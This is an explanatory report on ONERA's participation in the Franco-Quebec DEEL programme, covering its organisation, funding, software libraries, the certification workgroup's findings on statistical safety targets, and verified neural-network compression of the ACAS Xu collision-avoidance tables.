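# ONERA's participation in the DEEL project on dependable and explainable learning

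## What is DEEL, who runs it and what has it produced?

DEEL (DEpendable and Explainable Learning) is a Franco-Quebec research programme on machine learning for aircraft, trains, cars and other systems whose failure can kill people. It began in Toulouse in September 2018, and its university researchers work alongside engineers from companies such as Airbus, Thales and Renault. ONERA, the French public aerospace research laboratory, takes part mainly through DEEL's certification workgroup, which studies how systems containing machine learning could gain approval.

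Airliners depend on a great deal of software that people wrote instruction by instruction, and the rules for approving it assume it was written that way. Machine learning instead produces programs from data, and most of DEEL's work follows from that difference.

### Learned programs and the rules for aircraft

A neural network is a large arithmetic function. It passes numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule, for instance replacing any negative total with zero. The last layer gives the answer, such as "runway" or "no runway".

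In supervised learning, engineers collect examples that each pair an input x with the right answer u. They choose a family of functions h, whose behaviour depends on the weights θ, and a loss function that measures how far the answers of h are from the right ones. An algorithm then adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the loss over the whole set of examples. "Offline" means that this process ends before the system enters service, so the weights stay fixed in operation. A system that learned online would keep changing, and the version in flight could differ from the one the authority had examined. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) kept to offline supervised learning in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, the white paper of DEEL's certification workgroup, because it looked like a reasonable first step.

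A frozen network can still be wrong, and Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. Approximation error arises when the chosen family of functions contains nothing close to the true relation between x and u. Estimation error, also called generalisation error, arises because the training examples are only a sample of what the system will meet, so the function that fits them best may not fit the world best. Optimisation error arises when the algorithm settles on a mediocre set of weights although better ones exist. Generalisation error is the most troublesome for an aircraft maker because it concerns situations that the collected data may not contain.

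This becomes a practical problem in certification. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, defines certification as the evaluation of an argument in which the applicant has to convince the authority that a system, with its architecture, settings and protections against failure, complies with the regulations. The accepted way to do this is to follow mature standards. ARP4754 covers the development of an aircraft system as a whole, including what it must do and how serious its failure would be. Below that level, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronic hardware.

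DO-178C requires developers to trace system requirements to detailed software requirements, and those to code. They must use tests to show that the code meets the requirements, and must also show that the tests have exercised the code. The more serious the consequences of a failure, the more evidence the standard requires.

A neural network breaks this chain in the middle. Engineers can write down that a function must recognise runways, but they cannot write a requirement for weight number 40,312, and no single weight corresponds to anything in the specification. Exercising every line of code means little either, since the code consists of the same few loops of multiplication and addition whatever the network has learned. Delseny and colleagues put the difference in two points: data determine the behaviour of a learned component where instructions determine that of a classical one, and learning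 is a random process where classical programming is essentially deterministic. (The second point is about training. Two training runs can yield two different networks, though each of them, once frozen, is an ordinary fixed function.)

Sources differ on how large the gap in the standards is. Pagetti wrote that existing standards do not address products based on machine learning, notably the learning phase. *THEME 6* (2020), a slide deck from the Toulouse artificial intelligence institute ANITI, had gone further and called the standards "inapplicable", citing a 2015 NASA report. That is too strong for the aircraft as a whole. The same slides reproduce a plan from WG-114, the European standards group working on machine learning in aviation, that keeps ARP4754 above the learned component and DO-178 and DO-254 below it. The standards lack rules between those levels for managing data, training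 the model and verifying it once trained.

A new car model must conform to national and international norms, but its individual equipment is not certified. The DEEL workgroup therefore uses "certification" broadly, without always implying an outside authority.

### History and organisation

According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*, the project took shape in September 2017. IRT Saint Exupéry, which hosts DEEL in France, is a technology research institute in Toulouse and a private foundation with state support. CRIAQ, a Quebec consortium for aerospace research, and IVADO, a Montreal institute for data science, joined through a first agreement on 6 March 2018, while Quebec's premier, Philippe Couillard, was visiting Toulouse. Work started in France on 28 September 2018.

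Sources differ on when DEEL began in Quebec. France's IRT Saint Exupéry gives 15 May 2019, but *AI at the heart of aircraft* (2020), from the Institute Intelligence and Data (IID) at Université Laval, reports a launch on 14 September 2020 at an event alongside CRIAQ's annual meeting. IRT Saint Exupéry's own *AI and critical systems in aerospace, transport and mobility* (2022) says the Quebec community had been at work since 2020. The 2019 date probably marks a formal beginning and the 2020 date the start of funded research.

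DEEL also became part of ANITI, an interdisciplinary AI institute in Toulouse. In February 2019 the federation of Toulouse universities signed a partnership with IRT Saint Exupéry that brought DEEL's participants into the bid for ANITI, as Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées' *Transports autonomes* (2019) records. ANITI became one of four such institutes in France on 24 April 2019. DEEL's place in ANITI is one reason why sources credit the same work sometimes to DEEL and sometimes to ANITI.

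In January 2022 the French and Quebec organisations signed a broader collaboration agreement, mainly to make it easier for people, including students, to move between the two sides. The first phase ran until 2023. The second began in January 2024 and is due to last four years.

Five bodies now manage the programme. IRT Saint Exupéry and ANITI are responsible for it in France, and CRIAQ and IID lead it in Quebec with IVADO's help. Public bodies in France and Canada fund it, along with the participants. Delseny and colleagues thank the French state's investment programme and its National Research Agency, a Toulouse aerospace research network, and the industrial and academic members of IRT Saint Exupéry, who contributed funds and knowledge. They also name Canada's natural sciences and engineering research council and Quebec's economy ministry.

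The companies behind the French project in 2019 included Airbus, Airbus Defence and Space, Thales Avionics, Thales Alenia Space, Continental and Renault. The certification workgroup brought in others, including Safran, the railway operator SNCF, the electricity company EDF and the DGA, the French defence procurement agency. The four industrial partners in Quebec are Thales Canada, CAE, Bombardier and Bell Textron Canada. Université Laval announced at the launch that 20 research teams from five universities would work with them.

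Companies lend engineers to a shared DEEL team, where they work in one place with data scientists and mathematicians from the Toulouse laboratories. IRT Saint Exupéry compares the arrangement to research at the large digital companies, with open publication, open-source code and quick transfer into products. According to ANITI, members of the core team gave more than half of their time, while the companies' certification specialists gave 20 per cent and met for two days a month.

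DEEL's explainability team started on 31 October 2019 with seven staff, a doctoral student and two researchers. According to DEEL (2021), the team researched questions that the field had neglected, such as how to measure the quality of an explanation. It proposed, for example, that an explanation is inconsistent if it can support both a prediction and its opposite. The team also developed a software library with tutorials and tried it out on the companies' own cases, so engineers had software they could run while the research continued.

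Counts of the people involved range from 60 to more than 150. They seem to cover different groups, from the integrated team in the white paper to what IRT Saint Exupéry calls an ecosystem. The wider group meets in a monthly online seminar, the Carrefour DEEL, and at a public conference, MobiliT.AI, which had some 350 participants in 2021. The team has also tried to reach standards bodies beyond aviation. Capelle (2020) sent NIST, the American standards institute, the team's remarks on a draft about explainable AI (*Draft NISTIR8312 Comments*).

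### ONERA's place in the programme

ONERA works on aeronautics, space and defence. It groups its artificial intelligence research in an internal laboratory, AILab. ONERA says AILab brings together more than a hundred engineers and researchers from seven departments, who work on subjects from fundamental AI to perception and system autonomy. A very small part of that staff works on DEEL.

ONERA's formal status in DEEL is unclear. Delseny and colleagues count it among the industrial partners from aeronautics, alongside Airbus and Safran, even though it is a public laboratory. Slides from ANITI list ONERA's two participants, Claire Pagetti and Kevin Delmas, with the staff of IRT Saint Exupéry and apart from the companies that lent people at 20 per cent. The 2019 press release from Université Fédérale Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées lists ONERA as a partner of ANITI but does not include it among the companies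 it names for DEEL. ONERA contributed researchers, but none of these documents establishes whether it also pays into DEEL or holds its own membership.

### Money and output

For the first phase, 2018 to 2023, IRT Saint Exupéry reports a budget of 30 million euros and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. It counts over 80 publications, about 30 per cent of them in conferences or journals with the top grades (A or A*). It also lists eight software libraries, six of them open source, and more than 100 deliveries to industrial partners. These are the host institute's own figures, and it does not define a "delivery", which could be anything from a report to working code.

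The 30 million euros covers both France and Quebec. The 2019 press release gives that amount for five years of work with the Quebec partners, and IRT Saint Exupéry (2021) repeats it under the joint heading of DEEL France and DEEL Québec. Université Laval reports 7.5 million dollars for Quebec within an international total of 40 million. If these are Canadian dollars, as seems likely, the total was worth roughly 26 million euros at the exchange rate of the time, which is not far from the French figure.

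In 2022 ActuIA, a French trade publication, put the budget at "more than 15 million euros" over five years, which doesn't match the other figures. This can hardly be the French share alone, because subtracting Quebec's 7.5 million dollars from the 30 million euros leaves about 25 million euros. Since 15 million is half of 30 million, the figure may cover only the public or only the private contribution, but this is a guess because ActuIA gives no breakdown.

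The libraries are the easiest output to inspect. *Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolbox of methods for explaining a neural network's decisions and measures for judging the explanations. Oodeel works on already trained image classifiers and detects inputs unlike anything in their training data. Influenciae estimates how strongly each training example affected a model, which helps engineers find mislabelled or otherwise harmful examples.

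*Puncc* replaces a model's single answer with a range or set of answers that should contain the truth at a rate the user chooses, such as 90 per cent. It uses a method called conformal prediction. The user sets aside data that played no part in training, and the library measures the model's error on each of those cases, then makes new predictions wide enough to cover errors of the usual size. The guarantee holds only if new data are exchangeable with the data set aside, meaning that shuffling the two together would change nothing statistically, and this condition matters for aircraft. The guarantee also applies only on average, so it does not ensure 90 per cent for one particular landing in fog.

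IRT Saint Exupéry's project page lists a fifth open library, Deel-Lip, and a dataset of runway images, LARD. Deel-Lip is for networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. The institute may be including LARD in its count of six open-source libraries.

There is little evidence that DEEL's tools are used outside the project. ANITI has presented them to its industrial partners, but those partners overlap heavily with DEEL's own. Puncc had 403 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in August 2026, but a star is a bookmark and measures interest more than use. *conformalForecast* (2026), an R package for forecasting, cites the Puncc paper, which shows that people working on similar tools know of it. Puncc's own page mentions a study that applied it to forecasting gas demand, but two of that study's four authors also wrote the Puncc paper. This evidence suggests a modest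 following among specialists, but doesn't show that a DEEL library has been used in an approved aircraft system or in the process of approving one.

### Phase 2 and the Quebec arm

The second French phase still aims to certify AI-based systems and extends the work from images and numerical tables to text and combinations of images and text. An early result is a library for explaining language models, which DEEL produced with another programme, FOR. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) describe its two kinds of explanation in *Interpreto*. Attribution scores the words in the input by how much they contributed to the output. The concept-based method splits the network at a chosen layer, records the numbers that pass through that point for many texts, looks for recurring patterns in them, gives each pattern a readable label and estimates how much each one matters to the output.

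Poché and colleagues illustrate the difference with a practitioner who is debugging an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible, yet the predictions are often wrong. In the concept view, the model appears to barely separate fear from sadness, and the cause turns out to be that different data sources used different numbers for the same emotions. Word highlighting can hide this kind of fault. The classifiers in the public demonstration sort film reviews, emotions and news, which are far from aeronautical uses. The connection with DEEL's industrial side is through the contributors, who include engineers from Thales Avionics and Ampere.

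The Quebec arm ended its first programme in December 2025. IID's *DEEL* reports an investment of 6.7 million dollars from the four companies, the Quebec government (through CRIAQ) and the Canadian research council. This is less than the 7.5 million announced in 2020, and IID does not explain the difference. The programme produced more than 67 scientific publications, with over 1,000 citations in total, and provided training through 24 doctorates, seven master's degrees and six postdoctoral fellowships. Applied projects dealt with detecting whether pilots are alert, predicting when aircraft need maintenance, and making aeronautical classification systems interpretable. Adding the 67 publications to the 80 from IRT Saint Exupéry could count some twice, since the periods overlap and the French institute describes its total as that of the whole project.

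A second Quebec programme is to run from 2026 to 2031. Researchers at Université de Montréal will lead the work on robustness and interpretability, those at Polytechnique Montréal will lead on reliability, and those at Université Laval will lead on agency. IID also plans to include foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems), privacy and cybersecurity. The stated goal is to move from showing what AI could do in critical systems to developing solutions that companies can deploy.

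## Who from ONERA took part, and what did the certification workgroup conclude?

Two ONERA researchers, Claire Pagetti and Kevin Delmas, belonged to DEEL's certification workgroup. Pagetti, a research director, works on embedded computing, especially on running neural networks on aircraft processors with predictable results and timing. She also works on formal verification, proving mathematically that a program has a property for every input in a given set. Delmas works on safety assessment, the study of how the failure of one part could endanger a whole system. According to ANITI, Pagetti, Delmas and Adrien Gauffriau of Airbus supervise a doctoral thesis on how well neural networks withstand failures in avionics equipment.

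ONERA's participants were a small minority in the group. Delseny and colleagues list 28 contributors to the 2021 white paper, most of them from companies. Separate subgroups wrote the chapters on the main challenges, but the list does not show who wrote what, so it can't be used to credit a particular passage to ONERA.

### The workgroup and Pagetti's chairs

Pagetti also held a research chair at ANITI called CertifAI, which had its own doctoral students. The chair's own aims were to run learned systems safely on new kinds of processor and to verify formally that a whole system behaves safely. ANITI names four co-chairs: Delmas, Charles Lesire-Cabaniols of ONERA, Thomas Carle of the Toulouse computer science laboratory IRIT, and Jérémie Guiochet of LAAS, another Toulouse laboratory.

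The chair and the workgroup shared people. Gauffriau and Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus both collaborated with the chair; Gauffriau also contributed to the white paper, and Ducoffe belonged to DEEL's core research team. Guiochet spoke to the workgroup as a guest. Lesire-Cabaniols is not among the white paper's contributors. ANITI describes the workgroup as a separate initiative in which members of the chair are active, yet it includes the DEEL white paper in its list of the chair's publications. Including it is defensible because Pagetti and Delmas worked on the paper, but anyone relying on the list would credit the chair with the work of 28 people.

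The principal investigators of the successor chair, CertifEmbAI, are Pagetti, Ducoffe and Gauffriau, and its co-chairs are Carle, Delmas and Guiochet. Its members develop small, verifiable networks, then move them onto aircraft hardware without changing what the networks compute. The workgroup had chosen not to cover this subject.

### How the group worked

The workgroup first met in April 2019. By March 2022 it had held 48 sessions of what Pagetti calls acculturation, in which certification specialists and AI researchers taught each other their fields. The certification specialists also had to learn from one another, because the aviation, rail and car industries judge safety differently.

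French railways have long accepted a new system if it is, overall, at least as safe as a comparable existing one. The railway software standard EN 50128 allows AI for tasks such as predicting faults, but only at the lowest safety integrity level. For cars, a newer standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) covers situations that nobody foresaw during development and sets out a process for making them rarer. Aircraft makers start from the severity of each possible failure, which determines how rare that failure must be.

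Short projects, or "sprints", followed the teaching and dealt with real cases, including an aircraft collision-avoidance system and the recognition of railway signals. An early paper, *Identifying challenges to the certification of machine learning for safety critical systems* (2020), had 21 authors, including Pagetti and Delmas. The group finished a first version of the white paper in June 2020 and published a much revised one in March 2021. Its reviewers included Guillaume Soudain of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), though according to a note in the white paper, the content does not commit the reviewers or their employers.

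### What the white paper covers

Delseny and colleagues considered only offline supervised learning. They left out cybersecurity and the implementation of a trained model in software and hardware, and barely touched on maintenance. They included systems at every level of criticality, even those whose failure would be catastrophic.

Since existing standards set no objectives for learning, the group asked which properties a learned system should have if anyone is to certify it, and settled on eight:

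| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Auditability | How far an independent examiner can check the development and verification of the system |
| Data quality | How far the data are free of defects and have the desired features |
| Explainability | How far people can understand the model's behaviour |
| Maintainability | The ability to extend or improve the system while it still meets its unchanged requirements |
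| Resilience | The ability to keep operating after an error or fault |
| Robustness | Globally, performing the intended function on abnormal or unknown inputs; locally, responding alike to similar inputs |
| Specifiability | How far a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely |
| Verifiability | The ability to evaluate an implementation and determine that it meets its requirements |

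The group considered these properties necessary but not sufficient. Pagetti's 2022 slides list eleven, adding repeatability, provability and monitorability.

Delseny and colleagues then looked for obstacles to these properties in three ways. They first went through the steps of a typical development process, looking for human choices that could introduce a fault. For example, if every weight is set to zero before training, units that start out identical receive identical corrections and never learn different things. The group had hoped to trace each fault to its effect on the safety of the system, but training is too opaque for that, so they traced the faults only as far as the eight properties.

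### Comparisons with technology already in service

The group also asked whether authorities had already approved something similar. The Kalman filter, which aircraft use to estimate their position, looks like a promising precedent. It predicts where the aircraft should be, compares this prediction with noisy measurements, and weights each according to its expected error. Like a neural network, it makes statistical estimates and depends on empirical data, so correct code does not guarantee good estimates.

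Aviation handles this with a standard for satellite positioning equipment, DO-229, which specifies the type and number of tests. This works because engineers have good statistical models of the filter's surroundings, including satellite errors and the effects of the upper atmosphere. The filter also has few inputs and contains a physical model of motion. Nobody has a comparable model of everything a camera might see from a train. Even with such models, this approach would require a separate standard for each learned function.

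The workgroup also compared neural networks with commercial processors, which are so complex that an aircraft maker treats them partly as black boxes. Authorities accept these processors on evidence of maturity, such as long service, wide use and a falling rate of newly discovered defects. Every program on a processor uses the same exactly defined instruction set, so experience in millions of phones and appliances is some evidence of how the processor will behave in an aircraft. A network trained for one task on one aircraft has no such history, and its inputs vary far more.

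Statistical estimates of worst-case execution time, the upper bound on how long a program can take on a given processor, didn't carry over easily either. Engineers support those estimates with analysis of the hardware and software, rather than judging a black box by its outputs alone.

These precedents show that aviation already accepts some components that are statistical or hard to inspect, but in each case it has relied on some other knowledge as well.

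### Starting from techniques that behave well

For the third analysis, the group worked in the opposite direction, picking techniques with a property that certification needs and asking what they could be used for. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit tests, so anyone can read the reasons, and the tree provides the detailed software requirements that a neural network lacks. Its drawbacks are instability and trouble with missing data.

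For neural networks, the group pointed to Reluplex, a program that can prove properties for every input in a region without testing each one. It had worked on networks of eight layers with 300 units each, including one for collision avoidance. The properties must be linear statements about the network's inputs and outputs. This works for distances and speeds, but no one can write "there is a red signal ahead" as a linear condition on pixels.

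From this, the group identified seven main challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. All but probabilistic assessment match properties on the list. Two other listed properties, auditability and maintainability, do not have their own chapters.

The white paper mostly breaks these challenges down into research questions, including how engineers can find behaviour that training added and nobody specified, how to measure whether two networks meant to back each other up are really different, and when testing may stop. The group left open how far, if at all, certification needs explainability. It suggested that a model could stay a black box where the safety assessment requires nothing more, and that a complete formal proof at the end might justify lighter checks earlier.

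### From error rates to safety targets

For a large transport aircraft, no single failure may cause the loss of a highly critical function such as flight control, and the rate of loss must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour. A machine learning engineer would more likely give an error rate per image, such as one misclassification in a thousand. Delseny and colleagues show how to convert between the two using a pedestrian detector, whose hourly failure rate depends on its surroundings as well as the model. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the detector fails 0.06 times an hour in a city where the car meets one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour on a country road where it meets one an hour.

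At one obstacle a minute, a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows about 1.7 errors per 100 billion obstacles, if every error counts as a failure.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a network's error rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure, or about 4.7 billion with a single failure. If each test is an hour of operation, three billion tests last about 340,000 years. These figures assume that the network is frozen and the tests are independent. If the network errs with probability p on each test, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no higher than 0.05, which gives n = ln(20)/p, or roughly 3/p.

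The need for independent tests adds to the difficulty, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical and cannot count as separate tests. The tests must also resemble real service, which is hard to show for rare conditions.

The white paper uses a different method, based on a theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis that bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in use. The bound is roughly proportional to the square root of VC/N, where N is the number of training examples and VC measures the complexity of a family of functions. With VC at 10⁵, a plausible value for deep learning, a gap of 10⁻⁵ requires about 10¹⁵ examples. Delseny and colleagues call this theoretically correct but practically intractable. The number is so large because the theorem has to cover every function that training might have chosen. Testing one finished network on fresh data takes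 far fewer examples, since 300,000 tests without a failure would support a failure rate below 10⁻⁵. Neither method is practical for a rate of 10⁻⁹.

Even for ordinary systems, aircraft makers establish a failure rate of one in a billion by calculation rather than by testing the whole system. They measure the failure rates of components, which fail often enough to count, and calculate how likely it is that several fail together. The calculation excludes software because standards treat its faults as systematic, meaning that the same conditions always produce them, and try to prevent them through disciplined development. Delseny and colleagues argue that learned software also has random errors, and that its specification should state an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware.

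This argument can be challenged, because only the input to a frozen network varies, as with ordinary software. In practice, though, engineers expect a trained network, unlike ordinary software, to be wrong on some fraction of valid inputs and cannot list which ones, so it is natural to describe its errors as a rate. The group warned that its chapter on probability was unfinished and might contain inaccuracies.

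Its practical advice depends on how the model's error rate compares with the acceptable risk. If the error rate is much higher, stricter development will not help, and the designer has to add an independent safeguard that catches the errors. If the two are similar, both model errors and engineering mistakes need to be controlled. Existing standards are sufficient only if the error rate is far below the acceptable risk.

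### Three kinds of statistical guarantee

Delmas took the question further with Alecu, Bonnin and others in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (2022). They worked through one railway and one automotive example and found current performance far from what the safety objectives require. They then questioned several ways of reducing the error rate: combining different models, monitoring them, letting a model decline to answer, applying conformal prediction, and using several observations over time.

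Combining models may reduce errors less than expected because the models may fail on the same cases. Two models that each err once in a thousand cases would both err once in a million if their errors were independent. If the second model also fails on a tenth of the cases the first gets wrong, both err once in ten thousand cases, a hundred times as often. Models trained on similar pictures probably do fail on the same pictures. Repeated observations have the same weakness, since fog that hides a signal in one frame will hide it in the next.

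Conformal prediction, the method behind DEEL's Puncc library, comes with a mathematical guarantee. Pagetti's slides on this work distinguish three versions of this guarantee, which differ in what they average over. Below, D is the data used to build the system, x is a particular new input and α is the permitted error rate.

- **Averaged over training sets and future inputs:** P(error) ≤ α, where chance governs both D and the input. Standard conformal prediction provides this.
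- **For one training set, averaged over inputs:** P(error | D) ≤ α. This concerns the system that the company actually built, and it takes more data.
- **For one training set and one input:** P(error | D, x) ≤ α. Pagetti calls this the ideal, but it requires knowledge of how inputs are distributed.

A company has only one training set, so a guarantee that holds on average over all the sets it might have collected may not hold for its own. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) demonstrates this by building many failure predictors from different datasets. Conformal prediction met its target on average, but many individual predictors missed it. An alternative method, PAC-Bayes, let the designer make the share of predictors that missed the target as small as desired.

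The 3/p calculation gives a guarantee for one finished system, averaged over inputs and held with 95 per cent confidence. This suits aviation's numerical targets, which are also averages, measured per flight hour. But an average can hide a dangerous condition. If a signal detector errs on 1 per cent of signals overall, and 5 per cent of signals appear in heavy snow, it could be wrong on 0.5 per cent of signals in clear weather and 10.5 per cent in snow. A driver in a snowstorm needs a guarantee for the present input, which data alone can hardly supply because exactly the same image almost never occurs twice.

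Researchers around DEEL have since tried conformal prediction on railway signals. Andeol, Fel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the height and width of the boxes that a detector draws around signals so that the boxes met a success rate chosen in advance. They used an exploratory set of images from the train operator's viewpoint and presented the work as a first step. The method makes the detector's uncertainty explicit, which is useful to a safety engineer, but it does not improve the detector itself.

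### What reached the aviation guidance

WG-114, part of the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, and G-34, a committee of the US-based standards body SAE International, are jointly drafting the missing guidance on machine learning. The document is numbered ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE.

The DEEL workgroup aimed to influence such documents. In 2020, ANITI described the white paper as input for certification groups and reported regular discussions with EASA. Pagetti's 2022 slides list input to WG-114 and G-34 as an outcome of the practical trials. Both sources document a contribution, but neither identifies a passage of ED-324 that came from DEEL.

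The remaining evidence is that some members of the workgroup also sat on WG-114, as did members of Pagetti's chairs. In *towards AI-based applications certification*, Pagetti lists active participation in drafting ARP6983 among the CertifAI chair's main accomplishments, along with an implementation process of the kind the guidance promotes. This work, which Pagetti credits to the chair rather than to DEEL, concerns the subject that DEEL's white paper left out. The current chairs of WG-114 come from Airbus and Thales, both DEEL partners, but neither person contributed to the white paper.

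Both groups confined themselves to offline supervised learning, and both identified the missing link between requirements and learned weights. These similarities do not show which group influenced the other, if either did, because the standards committee also began in 2019 and published its statement of concerns within months of the white paper.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that stops at assurance level C, the middle of five levels, whereas the white paper also covered the most critical systems. The committee presents the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit seems prudent in light of the numbers above. Level C normally applies to failures that may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, so the 3/p rule requires about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is demanding but conceivable.

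The draft also departs from the workgroup's idea of treating a model's errors like random hardware failures. Under the draft, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The draft still allows for performance thresholds and accepted error, so the two positions differ less in practice than in principle.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

ED-324 is running late. An earlier version of the working group's page at EUROCAE gave a publication target of 31 December 2025. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, brought about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from the public that August. By then the committee was aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information, worked use cases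 and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

The title changed from a "process standard" for products implementing AI in the 2025 consultation to "considerations" for systems implemented with machine learning in the October 2026 listing.

EASA has published its own guidance in a 283-page concept paper, which is not a binding regulation. The paper's second issue covers Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning applications, which assist people or work in a team with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving toward requirements for particular domains of aviation, as companies demonstrated AI systems for the cockpit, safety and certification in Cologne. That autumn, a manufacturer seeking approval for a learned function could work from EASA's guidance and the draft of ED-324, but the final standard had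 not yet been published.

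## Can neural networks replace the tables of a collision-avoidance system?

DEEL's certification workgroup used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, as a practical trial. The system looks up its decisions in tables that fill several gigabytes, more than a typical aircraft computer can hold. Small neural networks can imitate the tables in about a thousandth of the space, but they sometimes give a different manoeuvre, and a wrong turn close to another aircraft could cause a collision.

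### Looking up a manoeuvre

The horizontal part of ACAS Xu picks one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict (carry on), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one by 3 degrees (Claviere, 2020, *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*). The choice depends on the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

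Engineers computed the tables in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next situations with known probabilities, and calculated the expected penalty for every advisory in every situation. In flight, the system looks up the penalties for the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest one.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five such tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers every combination of 10 times, 41 distances, 39 bearings, 39 headings and 12 speeds for each of the two aircraft, a total of nearly 90 million situations. One table takes 944 MB, so all five take about 4.7 GB. The latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen,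 Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

Stanford researchers proposed replacing the tables with 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine time ranges. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and estimates the cost of each of the five advisories.

Published sizes for the tables and the networks vary. Claviere and *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) put the tables at 2 GB, while ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023) puts them at 4 GB. Christensen and colleagues report that the horizontal table exceeds 2 GB even after heavy thinning, and that a computer would need at least 4 GB of memory to run the system with it. For the networks, Claviere gives 2.4 MB and the other two sources give about 3 MB. The lower figure counts only the weights. Each of the 45 networks has 13,305 adjustable numbers, which take 53 kB at four bytes each, for a total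 of 2.4 MB.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) report a reduction from 4 GB to 150 MB for the same 45 networks in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. The weights make up less than 2 per cent of the 150 MB, so that figure must include something else, perhaps working memory.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to the networks' performance. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95 per cent of the tables' advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network could score well there by never advising a turn. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the original networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of situations where the drone should carry on, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it should turn. Some of this disagreement may come from later changes to the tables, since the networks imitate an early prototype.

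In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) followed whole encounters instead of single advisories and found some in which the networks failed to keep the aircraft apart. They could prove safety under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's speeds.

### Checking the networks box by box

Damour and colleagues, including Pagetti, kept the networks but added a "safety net", a small extract of the original tables for situations where a network might be wrong. ANITI credits the work to a collaboration with DEEL's certification workgroup and the avionics company Collins.

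New networks were trained and tested on the entire table. Testing on the training data would normally hide any generalisation error, but this table contains every case that matters, so the aim is for the networks to memorise it.

The team then divided the space of possible inputs into boxes, using the values in the tables as edges. A box might contain every situation in which the distance, bearing and heading each lie between two neighbouring table values. For each box, the method works as follows:

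1. Collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners of the box. These are the permitted ones.
2. Calculate every advisory that the network could give anywhere inside the box.
3. If all of the network's possible advisories are permitted, mark the box as proved. If not, store it in the safety net.
4. In flight, check whether the present situation falls in a stored box. If it does, use the table extract, and otherwise use the network.

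If the table gives "weak left" at some corners of a box and "strong left" at the others, a network that can only output "strong left" in that box passes, but one that could also output "clear of conflict" fails. In 87 per cent of boxes the table permits only one advisory, so a network passes there only if it always outputs that advisory.

Step 2 is formal verification. The program DeepPoly first calculates a range certain to contain all the network's outputs for a box. This range may be wider than the true one, so DeepPoly can prove that a box is good but not that it is bad. It took about 15 minutes for each type of network. Two exact but slower programs, Reluplex and Planet, then ran for 48 to 63 hours on the boxes that DeepPoly had left undecided.

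To keep the problem manageable, the team fixed the drone's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and assumed the aircraft were already at the same height. This left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. The team considers these speeds the worst case "most of the time", which is a reason to start with them but does not prove anything about other speeds.

When both speeds vary, there are about 36.8 million boxes in five dimensions. The 12 speed values give 11 intervals for each aircraft, so the total is 304,000 × 11 × 11 = 36,784,000. The paper prints this as 36,784·10⁶ with a decimal comma, which an English reader could mistake for 36.8 billion.

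A three-dimensional box is defined by two opposite corners with three coordinates each, which take 24 bytes at four bytes a number. Damour and colleagues report 974 kB of stored boxes for the original Stanford networks, or about 40,600 boxes, 13 per cent of the total. For two networks of their own, they report 4.1 kB and 4.0 kB, or about 170 boxes each. Christensen and colleagues attribute 162 kB and 39 kB to the same study, which would mean about 6,750 and 1,625 boxes. The sources do not resolve this conflict, but even the larger figures are far smaller than the tables. All these figures cover only the box coordinates, and the safety net also needs the corresponding table entries.

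### Networks that are easier to verify

Verification took days because small changes in the input can have large and irregular effects on an ordinary network's output. DEEL's Deel-Lip library limits those effects during training.

A function has a Lipschitz bound L if moving its input by any distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. The bounds of successive layers multiply, so six layers with a bound of 2 each give the network a bound of 64. Deel-Lip keeps the bound of each layer at 1, which keeps the bound of the whole network at 1.

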